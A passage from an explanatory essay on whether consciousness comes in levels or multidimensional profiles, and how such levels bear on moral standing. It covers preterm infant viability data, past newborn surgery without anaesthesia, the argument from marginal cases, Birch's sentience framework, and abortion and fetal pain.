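It applies less well to a healthy child at different ages. A four-year-old remembers more than a newborn, controls its actions better and understands more about itself, so it ranks higher in almost every respect. But infants also lose some abilities as they grow. In 2002 Olivier Pascalis and colleagues found that six-month-olds could tell individual monkey faces apart, while nine-month-olds and adults could do so only with human faces. Janet Werker and Richard Tees had found in 1984 that infants lose the ability to distinguish some foreign speech sounds during their first year. These losses are small compared with what children gain, but a researcher who measured only face perception might rank the younger infant higher.

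### Profiles with several dimensions

In 2020 Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed describing each species by a profile instead of a level. Their profile has five dimensions:

- how richly the animal perceives, assessed separately for each sense
- how rich its positive and negative feelings are
- how unified its experience is at a single time
- how far it links experiences across time, through memory and planning
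- how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world

Scrub jays and octopuses illustrate how two profiles can cross, with each animal higher than the other on some dimensions. The table lists the kind of evidence that might bear on each dimension. Much of it concerns abilities, so it would tell us about experience only if these animals are conscious and use the abilities consciously.

| Dimension | Scrub jay | Octopus |
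|---|---|---|
| Perception | Good colour vision | Probably colour-blind, but its suckers taste what they touch |
| Feeling | Loses interest in a food after eating its fill of it | Avoids a place where it received a painful injection, and prefers one where it received pain relief |
| Unity | The two halves of a bird's brain have limited connections | More neural tissue in and around the arms than in the central brain |
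| Time | Remembers what it hid, where and when, and stores food for the next morning | Remembers for days, but the evidence for planning is much weaker |
| Self | May hide its food again if another jay was watching | A severed arm avoids gripping octopus skin |

The jay is ahead in linking events across time, and the octopus is ahead in the combination of taste and touch. To put them in a single order, one has to decide how much each dimension counts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the jay scores 1 for taste and touch and 4 for time, while the octopus scores 4 and 2. If time receives a share *w* of the total weight and taste and touch receive the rest, the scores are:

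- jay: 1 × (1 − *w*) + 4*w* = 1 + 3*w*
- octopus: 4 × (1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 4 − 2*w*

The octopus and the jay score equally when *w*, the weight on time, is 0.6. With equal weights, the octopus scores higher, by 3 to 2.5. If time counts for 80% of the total, the jay scores higher, by 3.4 to 2.4. Only the weight differs between these cases, and no experiment on the animals could establish its right value. One would have to choose it by deciding what "more conscious" means.

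Leonard Dung and Albert Newen developed a more detailed version in 2023, with ten dimensions and a list of abilities to test for each. They also separated whether a species is conscious from what its experience is like, two questions that a single ordering tends to merge. Some abilities are strong evidence that an animal is conscious, while others are only weak evidence of this but help to describe its experience. An animal could therefore have an unusual profile without being a borderline case of consciousness.

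The choice of dimensions remains a problem. Jonkisz, Wierzchoń and Binder (2017), in *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness*, use only four, and theirs are of a different kind:

- the quality of the experience
- how abstract its content is
- how complex the mechanism that produces it is
- how useful it is for action

They agree with Bayne, Hohwy and Owen that one scale is not enough, but think consciousness can still come in degrees along each dimension. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, might have rich experiences that do little to help them move. Researchers who use five, ten and four dimensions could draw quite different profiles of the same animal, and none of them has a rule for deciding when the list of dimensions is complete.

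Profiles are still better than ranks, because a researcher can disagree about one dimension without reranking the animal as a whole. They would also help with infants. Some versions of Changeux's scheme give a human newborn the same rank as an adult mouse, although the best evidence of memory is for sounds in the newborn and for places in the mouse.

### Levels that depend on one another

The four levels might still be ordered by dependence, with each level requiring the ones below it, even if higher levels do not involve more consciousness. A child cannot think about its own belief without first having one, so reflective consciousness requires simpler representations. Similarly, most people need sight to read, but learning to read does not make them see more.

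Jablonka and Ginsburg recognise three major transitions in the history of life, to living things, to conscious living things, and to conscious things that are also rational. Each new mode includes the earlier ones and adds new goals. A rational animal must therefore be conscious, but it need not feel hunger more intensely than a rat does. Schneirla's integrative levels can similarly be read as kinds of organisation that build on simpler ones.

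This defence also explains why evolution and childhood might resemble each other without recapitulation. If one ability is impossible without another, both processes have to produce the simpler one first. The resemblance would come from how the abilities depend on one another and would not require living species to form a line.

Unlike a scale of amount, this version makes a testable prediction that no creature will have a higher level while lacking one below it. The prediction seems likely to hold for the lowest level, since it is hard to see how a creature with no representations could recognise itself or think about its beliefs.

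The case for a single ordering is much weaker in the middle of the scheme. Changeux puts shared attention at the recursive level and mirror recognition at the next level. But cleaner wrasses have passed the mirror test, and nobody has shown that they point things out to share an interest. The wrasse's behaviour may fall short of self-consciousness, but evidence from children is harder to dismiss. Autistic children tend to point things out to share an interest less often than other children. Yet when Geraldine Dawson and Fleming McKissick gave the mirror test to 15 autistic children aged four to six in 1984, most of them recognised themselves. Mirror recognition therefore does not seem to depend on a typical pattern of shared attention.

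This leaves a branching structure in which minimal consciousness, or something like it, may be necessary for all the higher levels, while shared attention, self-recognition and memory for past episodes may develop largely independently of one another. Most children acquire these three abilities in a similar order, but the order could reflect when different brain networks mature or what adults encourage. An animal could acquire one without the others.

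### Whether the first experience can be borderline

Higher levels depend on minimal consciousness, which raises a further difficulty about where that level begins. An ability such as memory can begin by degrees, because an animal can remember a little for a short time. Experience is more puzzling because, according to one argument, either there is something it is like to be a creature or there is not. On this argument, even a faint, confused ache is still an experience. The philosopher Michael Antony has argued that we cannot even conceive of a case in between, because whenever we try to imagine a state that is only partly an experience, we imagine a weak experience instead.

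If he is right, there was a first conscious animal, whose parents had no experiences, and there is a first conscious moment in each human life. Both conclusions seem odd because the underlying changes are gradual. Parents and offspring usually differ very little, and fibres from the thalamus grow into the cortex over weeks. It is hard to believe that one mutation or one more fibre could make the difference between no experience and some.

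But gradual causes can have sudden effects, as when water cools steadily and then freezes. In the workspace theory, showing a stimulus for slightly longer can trigger ignition in the network, and a brain that slowly acquires the necessary connections might begin to ignite within a short time. On Lagercrantz's account of birth, a baby that has matured for months could wake within minutes. Consciousness could therefore begin suddenly in development even if evolution had no equivalent of birth.

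In integrated information theory, consciousness comes in degrees, but the difference between a tiny amount and none is absolute. In their 2015 article, also called *Consciousness*, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch write that the theory predicts graded consciousness, which can occur even in very simple systems. But it predicts none in a network whose signals travel in only one direction, however complicated the network. People who say that consciousness "comes in degrees" may mean only that the amount varies, which does not commit them to borderline cases.

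In a borderline case of consciousness, it would be neither definitely true nor definitely false that the creature has experiences. Baldness has borderline cases because no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2023 that consciousness probably has them too. He suggested that anyone who denies this has to accept that consciousness is everywhere, that it is confined to a very small group such as humans, or that it appears suddenly somewhere in a series of nearly identical creatures. He considered all three less plausible than the existence of borderline cases.

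He also replied to Antony. When we try to imagine a borderline experience, we try to imagine what it is like to have it, but if there is definitely something it is like, the case is not borderline. Our failure to imagine one therefore shows only that we were attempting something impossible. This removes an objection to borderline experience but does not explain what such a state would be. With borderline baldness, we can count the hairs and see why the word does not clearly apply. Nobody can yet give a comparable description of the facts that would make a worm or a fetus neither conscious nor unconscious.

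Irwin describes a proposal by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt that animals can be conscious if their sensory pathways have at least four levels of neurons, or in some cases three. They first chose four because most human sensory pathways have that many levels before perception occurs. Counting levels gives a definite answer for most animals, but the exception for three suggests that the boundary is partly a matter of judgement. The boundary may be in the wrong place if experience has a sharp beginning, and there may be no right place for it if the beginning is a grey area.

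Another possibility is that experience in preterm infants starts in brief episodes. An infant might have a few seconds of definite experience when it wakes, then none for hours, and the episodes might become longer and more frequent as it matures. Each episode would begin abruptly, but the infant's conscious life as a whole would develop gradually. Existing measurements cannot distinguish this from experience that slowly intensifies or from a long borderline period between unconsciousness and consciousness. Researchers average brain responses over many infants or stimuli, and the average can rise smoothly in all three cases.

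## Using levels to decide moral standing

Minimal consciousness, the lowest of Changeux's levels, has been used in an argument about which infants doctors should keep alive. In the last paragraph of their 2009 paper, Lagercrantz and Changeux wrote that its emergence "has been proposed as an ethical limit of human viability". They credited the idea to a 2007 article by Lagercrantz and to *The Ethical Brain*, by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga.

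### What the viability proposal allows

The proposal would let doctors withhold or withdraw intensive care from an infant that has severe brain damage and is also too immature for minimal consciousness, which in the 2009 paper meant born before about 26 weeks. Lagercrantz and Changeux did not suggest that doctors should let every infant below that limit die. They also used "viability" in an unusual way, for an ethical limit on whether doctors should try to keep an infant alive. Doctors normally call an infant viable if it could survive outside the womb with medical help.

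In 2014 Lagercrantz restated the idea more cautiously. He still thought infants born before 25 weeks were probably not conscious at birth. But he concluded that infants born at 23 weeks should probably receive care, because more than half of them survived in Sweden and doctors can misjudge the length of a pregnancy. If an extremely preterm infant showed signs of severe brain damage, he thought stopping treatment might be legitimate and that the parents should decide. He extended this to full-term infants whose brains had been so badly starved of oxygen that they had little prospect of a reasonable level of consciousness. He excluded infants with Down syndrome because they have the capacity to be conscious.

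In this version, the decision to treat an infant depends mainly on the infant's future and very little on its present level of consciousness. Lagercrantz would treat a healthy infant of 23 weeks although he thinks it is not yet conscious, and he would allow doctors to stop treating some full-term infants because of what they will never be able to experience. Doctors think about adults in the same way. A patient under general anaesthesia may have no experiences, but nobody takes that as a reason to let the patient die, because consciousness will return.

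A defender of the original limit could reply that the anaesthetised patient has a past, with plans and attachments, while an infant who has never been conscious has no mental life yet for death to interrupt. This difference is real, and it also comes up in arguments about abortion. But it would apply equally to infants with and without brain damage, so it cannot explain why the proposal singles out those with damage.

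### Survival and disability at 22 to 25 weeks

Many more of these infants survive now than when Lagercrantz first wrote about the limit. *Borderline Viable Infants* gives survival in an American research network for 2003–2007, and *Survival of Infants Born at 22 to 25 Weeks’ Gestation* covers 22,953 infants born at 636 American hospitals in 2020–2022. The British Association of Perinatal Medicine's 2026 guidance, *Perinatal Management of Extreme Preterm Birth Before 27 Weeks of Gestation*, collects figures from several countries. *Determinants of survival in extremely preterm infants born at 22–23 weeks* gives the latest Japanese figures.

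| Country and years | Infants counted | 22 weeks | 23 weeks | 24 weeks | 25 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2003–2007 | Births in a research network | 6% | 26% | 55% | 72% |
| United States, 2020–2022 | Given life support after birth | 35% | 55% | 72% | 82% |
| England and Wales, 2020–2021 | Given care aimed at survival | 21% | 42% | 69% | 78% |
| Sweden, 2017–2019 | Admitted to a neonatal unit | 46% | 70% | Not reported | Not reported |
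| Japan, 2018–2020 | Resuscitated after birth | 63% | 80% | Not reported | Not reported |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the survival rate depends heavily on which infants are counted. In England and Wales, 39 infants born at 22 weeks in 2020–2021 went home from hospital. They were 8% of the infants alive when labour began, 12% of live births, 21% of those whom doctors tried to save and about 30% of those who reached a neonatal unit. The 21% figure is the relevant one for a parent deciding whether to ask for treatment.

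Low survival can also result from a decision not to treat. *National Survival Rates among 22-Week Live Births in the United States* (Jaber, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,769 infants who received active treatment with 2,225 who did not. About 34% of the treated infants were alive after a year, against 8.6% of the others. The difference probably exaggerates the benefit, since doctors are more likely to treat infants who look strong, and an infant who dies within minutes has no time to receive most of the treatments the researchers counted. Even so, if a hospital never treats infants born at 22 weeks, almost none will survive, and its doctors may take this as evidence that treatment is futile.

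Practice differs enough between countries to make this a serious concern. *Outcomes of Preterm Infants Born at 22 to 23 Weeks' Gestation* (Isayama, Norman and colleagues, 2025) covered 5,019 infants admitted to intensive care in 11 neonatal networks. Even after adjustment for differences between the infants, estimated survival at 22 weeks ranged from 9% to 64% across the networks. *Outcomes of Infants Born at 21 Weeks' Gestational Age* (Hyland, Mat and colleagues, 2025) reported that 6 of 17 infants survived to go home from an Iowa hospital that tries to resuscitate selected infants born at 21 weeks. The infants were few and carefully chosen, but on most accounts all six survivors were born before they could have experienced anything, because the thalamic fibres of a 21-week infant have not yet entered the cortex.

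Parents care about other outcomes besides survival. BAPM estimates that one in three survivors born at 22 weeks has a severe impairment at the age of two, meaning the child cannot walk unaided, is blind, or has a hearing loss that a hearing aid cannot correct. The proportion falls to one in four at 23 weeks, one in five at 24 and one in nine at 25. The estimate for 22 weeks is very rough because the national data included only 20 children born that early.

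Better survival has not led to better health among survivors. *Long-term neurodevelopmental outcomes in extremely preterm infants born at 22–26 weeks gestation* (Ådén, Farooqi and colleagues, 2025) compared Swedish children born in 2004–2007 with those born in 2014–2016. Moderate or severe impairment affected 27% of the earlier group and 35% of the later one, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among children born at 23 weeks, 51% were impaired to this degree in both periods.

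### How doctors decide whom to treat

The British Association of Perinatal Medicine (BAPM) now asks doctors to estimate the chance that an infant will die or survive with severe impairment despite treatment. If that chance is above 90%, BAPM recommends care aimed at comfort. Between 50% and 90%, doctors and parents should decide together, guided by the parents' wishes, and below 50% doctors should start treatment. The estimate depends on weeks of pregnancy, the infant's sex and growth, whether the mother received steroids before the birth, and whether the hospital has a neonatal intensive care unit. BAPM advises against trying to save any infant born before 22 weeks.

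This threshold is based on prognosis. An infant of 22 weeks with a good prognosis may receive intensive care although it probably has no experiences yet, while an infant of 24 weeks with very poor growth may not. The guidance involves judging what kind of life is worth starting treatment for, and BAPM acknowledges that families differ over which disabilities they find acceptable. But that judgement is about the life the child would lead, not its level of consciousness at birth.

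Other wealthy countries set different thresholds for intensive care. In *A structured comparison and reflection on international position statements and professional guidance*, Peterson, Southwood and colleagues (2025) compared ten national guidelines, including the British one that BAPM has since revised. At 22 weeks, they classed eight as recommending comfort care, the American one as leaving the decision to individual assessment, and the Japanese one as recommending intensive care. By 24 weeks, none recommended comfort care as the standard approach.

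According to the American paediatrician and bioethicist Lantos, Sweden at one time recommended resuscitating premature infants from 22 weeks of gestation, Norway from 23 and Denmark from 24. Much of the disagreement was about whether too many survivors would be severely disabled. Danish and Swedish infants presumably become conscious at the same age, so a fact about consciousness could not have settled the disagreement.

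### Surgery on newborns with little anaesthesia

Doctors had earlier relied on a supposed threshold for experience, with worse consequences. Until the 1980s many newborns had surgery with little or no anaesthetic. In 1985 Jeffrey Lawson, who was born at 26 weeks, had heart surgery with a drug that paralysed him but nothing to stop him feeling pain. He later died. *To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) reports that his mother, Jill Lawson, made the case public and helped to change practice.

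People still dispute how often newborns had surgery with little or no anaesthetic. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from the 1980s on an operation that closes a blood vessel near the heart. In 77% of cases, the newborns received only a muscle relaxant, with or without nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. In 1991, the Los Angeles Times wrote that almost all premature babies had until recently been operated on without any anaesthetic. *Search for Relief From Pain* (1991), a letter to the paper from the assistant director of a newborn unit in Long Beach, called that claim "totally baseless". The report and the letter could both be right, because the report found minimal anaesthesia in one type of operation, while the letter denied that almost all premature babies had surgery with none.

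Doctors had several reasons for the practice. Anand and Hickey (1988), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, a reprint of their 1987 review, list three beliefs about newborns:

- they react to injury without using the cortex
- they will not remember the pain, so they cannot interpret it as adults do
- their nerves lack a full fatty coating, so pain signals cannot get through properly

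Dominsky and Solt give a more practical motive, that doctors feared the side effects of opiates in such small patients. The two explanations fit together, because a doctor who doubts that a baby can feel pain has little reason to accept even a small risk from a painkiller.

The argument about nerve coating was mistaken. Anand and Hickey pointed out that adults also feel pain through nerve fibres with little or no coating. A missing coating only slows the signal, and in a newborn the signal travels a shorter distance. The argument about memory is flawed because even if the baby forgets the operation completely, the pain could still have been terrible while it lasted.

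In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand, Wolfgang Sippell and Albert Aynsley-Green published a randomised trial of sixteen preterm babies (reprinted in *Discovering Pain in Newborn Infants*, 2019). All had the same heart operation with nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight also received the opiate fentanyl. The babies without fentanyl had much larger surges of stress hormones, broke down more muscle over the next few days, and had more circulatory and metabolic complications. Anand and Hickey's review reported that newborns under light anaesthesia had hormonal responses three to five times as large as those of adults, though shorter. It also described a trial of circumcision without anaesthetic, in which 90% of the circumcised babies behaved differently for more than 22 hours, compared with 16% of the uncircumcised babies.

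None of this proves that the babies felt pain, and Anand and Hickey did not claim that it did. They wrote that newborns' responses to injury matter whatever one's philosophical view of consciousness. This made their case much stronger, because even a surgeon who doubted that babies feel anything had a medical reason to give them fentanyl. Clinicians were still slow to act on the findings, according to *New techniques, new challenges*.

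The two possible mistakes carried very different harms. If doctors gave anaesthetic to a baby who could feel nothing, they exposed the baby to a risk from the drug, which careful dosing could reduce. If they withheld anaesthetic from a baby who could feel, they cut open a conscious patient who could not move. The doctors who withheld it had treated the lack of proof that babies could feel as permission, and proof was lacking partly because there had been so little research.

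### Setting the bar at each level

The table shows roughly who would and would not qualify if society gave full moral protection only to beings at or above one of Changeux's four levels. It uses the ages and animals from earlier sections.

| Bar | Humans below it | Animals above it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal consciousness | Fetuses and the youngest preterm infants | Mice and fruit flies, and worms on a loose reading |
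| Recursive consciousness | Babies until late in their first year, in Zelazo's model | Vervet monkeys, possibly some birds |
| Self-consciousness | Most children under about 18 months | Chimpanzees, and cleaner wrasse if the mirror test is enough |
| Reflective consciousness | Children under three to five | None known |

Some people with profound intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia would also not meet the higher thresholds. Nobody in this debate defends applying the highest threshold to young children, but some philosophers have argued that a right to life requires something close to self-consciousness.

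The best-known argument, from Michael Tooley's *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), is that a right to something depends on being able to want it. To want to go on living, a being must have a concept of itself as something that exists through time and has experiences. A newborn has no such concept, so Tooley concluded that it has no right to life, and he suggested drawing the legal line at about a week after birth. Sleeping adults keep their right because they have the concept and would want to live if they were awake.

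Changeux's scheme would make Tooley's conclusion far more drastic, although the scheme does not imply that conclusion. If the right to life depended on mirror recognition, healthy one-year-olds would not have it, and neither would most of the Kenyan children who froze in front of the mirror. Most people regard this consequence as a refutation of the argument. One can also deny the premise that having an interest in something requires being able to want it, since a baby may have an interest in getting a vaccine.

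Peter Singer separates killing from causing pain. In *Practical Ethics* (1979) he argues that any being able to suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that this interest counts equally whatever the being's species or intelligence. But he thinks killing is worse when the victim is aware of itself over time and has hopes for the future. In his view, a newborn's pain therefore matters as much as anyone's, but killing a newborn is not equivalent to killing an adult, though it is usually still very wrong because of its effect on the parents. Disabled people have long protested his view that parents might sometimes choose to end the life of a severely disabled newborn, objecting that he underestimates how good such lives can be.

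Setting the threshold for moral standing at minimal consciousness includes newborns, but it also includes a great many animals. Laboratories use millions of mice a year, and a spadeful of soil can contain thousands of worms. If every creature that meets the criterion has the same right to life as a child, gardening is gravely wrong. Few people would accept that, so anyone who uses the lowest level as the threshold needs to say that meeting it gives a being some moral claim, but not all the claims that people have.

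### The argument from marginal cases

Most people want a bar that all humans clear and all other animals do not. The argument from marginal cases is meant to show that no mental ability can provide one:

1. If animals lack full moral standing because they lack some ability, such as self-consciousness, then humans who lack that ability lack full standing too.
2. Newborns and people with the most severe intellectual disabilities lack the ability.
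3. They nevertheless have full moral standing.
4. So lacking the ability cannot be what deprives animals of full standing.

Some philosophers now call it the argument from species overlap, because calling a person "marginal" is insulting. The argument does not by itself show that animals have the same standing as people, because someone could reject the third step, as Tooley does for newborns, or find something other than a present ability that separates humans from animals.

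A newborn's potential could give it higher moral standing than a mouse, since the newborn will probably become self-conscious and the mouse never will. But the potential to gain a right does not usually give someone that right now. The heir to a throne, for example, has no right to give royal orders while the monarch is alive. Tooley imagined injecting a kitten with a chemical that would cause it to develop a mind like a human's. He thought it would not be seriously wrong to withhold the injection, or to neutralise the chemical before it acted, and concluded that potential alone gives no right to life. A supporter of the argument from potential can reply that a baby develops by its own nature, while the kitten needs outside help to start. That reply protects healthy newborns, but it excludes people with permanent disabilities that prevent self-consciousness, and it may extend to embryos from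 the moment of conception.

Others appeal to species membership. Carl Cohen argued in 1986 that all humans have rights, including those whose disabilities permanently prevent them from making moral choices, because humans are the kind of being that can make them. The difficulty is explaining why an individual's treatment should depend on what is normal for its group. James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee that had learned to read and talk, and asked whether a university could fairly refuse to teach it because other chimpanzees cannot read or talk. If the chimpanzee's exceptional abilities should count in its favour, it is hard to see why a human should be favoured for abilities that only other humans have.

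A third group of philosophers thinks it is a mistake to look for a property that gives a being moral standing. Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe intellectual disabilities, argues that people matter morally as someone's child and as members of families and communities. This fits how parents and nurses think about a preterm infant better than any list of abilities does. It also gives a good reason why parents owe more to their own baby than to a stranger's. But a baby whom everyone has abandoned surely still has moral standing, even without those relationships. Kittay can reply that the baby is still some mother's child, but then it is unclear why a mouse, which also had a mother, is so different.

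None of the replies is decisive, and people may reasonably combine them. No reply makes a baby's moral standing depend on which of the four levels it has reached.

### Levels, suffering and how much interests count

A being's level does not determine whether it can suffer. A robot might meet Changeux's criterion without any experience, and even a conscious being might be unable to suffer. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines creatures who see and think consciously but never feel pleasure, pain or emotion. He calls them Vulcans, after the characters in *Star Trek*. If moral standing required the capacity to suffer, Vulcans would have none, despite being highly reflective. Chalmers thinks it would clearly be wrong to kill one for convenience, so he concludes that consciousness matters morally even without such feelings.

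A higher level does not guarantee worse suffering either. An adult can dread an operation for weeks and grieve over its results, which a baby cannot do. But the adult knows what the operation is for and that the pain will stop. A baby or a mouse may be aware of nothing except the pain. Which of them suffers more will probably depend on the case, and the four levels provide no way to work it out.

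Philosophers also disagree about how much suffering counts. For Singer, equal pain has equal weight wherever it occurs. Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that the same pain counts for less in a being with a simpler mind. On his view, a ranking of minds would matter a great deal, and the difficulty of weighing several dimensions against one another, as in comparing jays with octopuses, would be a moral problem as well as a scientific one. The argument from marginal cases also applies to Kagan's view, because a newborn's mind is simpler than an adult pig's in many respects. He responds partly by giving weight to what an individual could have become.

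In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan treats death differently from pain. He argues that the strength of one's interest in surviving depends on how closely one's present mind is connected to one's future life through memory, intention and character. A newborn who dies loses a whole lifetime but has almost no mental connection to it. McMahan therefore thinks that a newborn's interest in avoiding a painful operation can be as strong as anyone's, while its interest in surviving is weaker than an adult's. Many parents would find the second claim impossible to accept. Even someone who rejects that claim can use the distinction between pain and death to ask for a newborn's pain relief without first settling how bad its death would be.

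### Birch's precautionary framework

Jonathan Birch proposes a way to make policy without deciding who is conscious. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he uses "sentience" narrowly, to cover only good or bad feelings. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if it meets two conditions. The evidence must show a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough must be known about the being to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. If a being doesn't meet both conditions but more research might change that, he calls it an "investigation priority".

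Birch does not require experts to agree on a theory. If at least one credible theory, supported by evidence, implies that an animal may be sentient, that can be enough to make it a candidate. Once it is one, people have to decide which precautions are proportionate. Birch asks whether a precaution would:

- be permissible in principle, given the values that people share
- reduce the risk to an acceptable level
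- go no further than is reasonably necessary
- be consistent with how society handles similar risks

He would give this decision to panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, because it depends on values as well as facts.

The framework treats all adult vertebrates as candidates, along with octopuses and their relatives, crabs, lobsters and insects. In 2021 Birch led a review for the British government of more than 300 studies on octopuses, crabs and related animals. The reviewers looked for eight signs of sentience, such as whether an animal guards a wound and whether it will give up something it values to get pain relief. Parliament then included these animals in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which requires a committee to examine how government policy affects them. The Act did not ban boiling lobsters alive, although the review had recommended a ban wherever a more humane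 method is available. The nematode met most of Changeux's clauses only on a loose reading, so it seems to fit Birch's category of "investigation priority" better than "candidate".

Birch also regards human fetuses as sentience candidates from about the start of the second trimester, because some credible theories place the basis of feeling in the midbrain. A criterion based on thalamic fibres would set the date about ten weeks later. He has in mind precautions such as pain relief during fetal surgery. He does not think candidacy gives a fetus a right to life, because in his framework it justifies only proportionate steps against suffering.

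This approach would have prevented surgeons' mistake of operating on newborns without adequate pain relief. In 1980 nobody could prove that babies felt pain, but the possibility was realistic and surgeons could have taken precautions. The approach also avoids the worst result of a single threshold, because an insect can have moral standing without getting the same protections as a child.

Ben Diggles and colleagues argued in 2024 that the evidence of pain in fish and aquatic invertebrates is too weak to justify such policies, and that precautions impose costs on people who depend on fishing. Birch can answer that the test of proportionality is meant to account for these costs. But much depends on the words "realistic" and "credible", and two careful people could disagree about whether they apply to the same animal.

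Jeff Sebo argues that we should give some weight to any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience. Suppose that farms kill a trillion insects a year and that each has a 1% chance of being sentient. The expected number of sentient victims is then ten billion, more than the number of people alive. Birch resists this multiplication because nobody knows whether the right figure is 1% or 0.01%, and tiny changes in a guess would determine policy. His caution is understandable, but it means that his framework doesn't make clear how much the number of insects should count.

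Another worry is that the citizens' panels may be biased, since their members are all human and many will eat the animals they are discussing. A panel in 1970 might well have approved of how surgeons then treated babies. Birch replies that experts have the same biases and less of a mandate. That is fair, but the panels could still make biased decisions.

### Abortion and fetal pain

Some people think the limit on abortion should be set at the beginning of sentience. L. W. Sumner argued in 1981 that a fetus gains moral standing when it becomes sentient, which he placed in the second trimester. Lagercrantz similarly wrote in 2014 that the limit of 22–24 weeks in many countries "makes sense", because it is close to the earliest date he gives for consciousness. This view is attractive because it explains why many people regard a late abortion as more serious than an early one. It is weakened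 by uncertainty about the date, which would move by months if a theory based on the midbrain were correct.

Many people on each side of the abortion debate think consciousness is not the issue. Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers in 1971 to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless he shares their kidneys for nine months. The violinist is fully conscious and has a right to life, but Thomson argued that neither gives him a right to use someone else's body. If she is right, a woman may end a pregnancy even if the fetus is a person. Opponents reply that pregnancy usually follows from a voluntary act, that parents owe their children more than strangers owe each other, and that many abortions kill the fetus rather than just withdraw support.

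Many people hold that a human life deserves protection from conception, so it makes no difference when the fetus starts to feel. Don Marquis gave a secular argument in 1989. He proposed that killing an adult is wrong mainly because it takes away a valuable future, and that a fetus has such a future too, so an unconscious fetus would lose as much as a conscious one. Critics reply that a fetus with no mental life has no connection to that future, as McMahan would say, or was never a subject who could be deprived of anything.

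Abortion law has mostly used criteria other than consciousness. British law generally allows abortion up to 24 weeks, with exceptions after that for serious danger to the woman or severe fetal abnormality. In the United States, the Supreme Court prevented states from banning abortion before viability until 2022, when it overturned that rule in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. States may now set their own limits, and many ban most abortions well before the earliest recorded activity in the fetal cortex. Oddly, a viability limit moves earlier when intensive care improves, although the fetus has not changed.

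Fetal pain has nevertheless influenced some laws. In 2010 Nebraska banned most abortions from 20 weeks after fertilisation, or about 22 weeks of gestational age, on the grounds that the fetus could feel pain. In *Dobbs* the Court listed mitigating fetal pain among a state's legitimate interests. But pain alone does not justify a ban, because a doctor could give the fetus an anaesthetic. Utah passed a law in 2016 requiring something like this from 20 weeks. Equally, proof that a fetus feels nothing would not show that abortion is permissible, since it is wrong to kill an adult painlessly. The question also affects relatively few abortions. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, more than nine in ten American abortions in 2021 took place by 13 weeks, and about 1% at 21 weeks or later.

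Surgery on a fetus that is expected to live raises the question of pain separately from abortion. Surgeons in the United States carry out about 1,500 such operations a year, according to Dominsky and Solt. *The fetal pain paradox* criticizes doctors for taking a grimace or a surge of stress hormones as evidence of pain in a preterm infant of 25 weeks but dismissing the same response as a reflex in a fetus of the same age. The fetus is more likely to be asleep in the womb, which might justify some of this difference. But a surgeon can give a painkiller without deciding whether the fetus is awake, because the drug also reduces the stress response and can help keep the fetus still. The surgeon has to weigh these benefits against the risks to the fetus and to the woman, who receives many of the same drugs.
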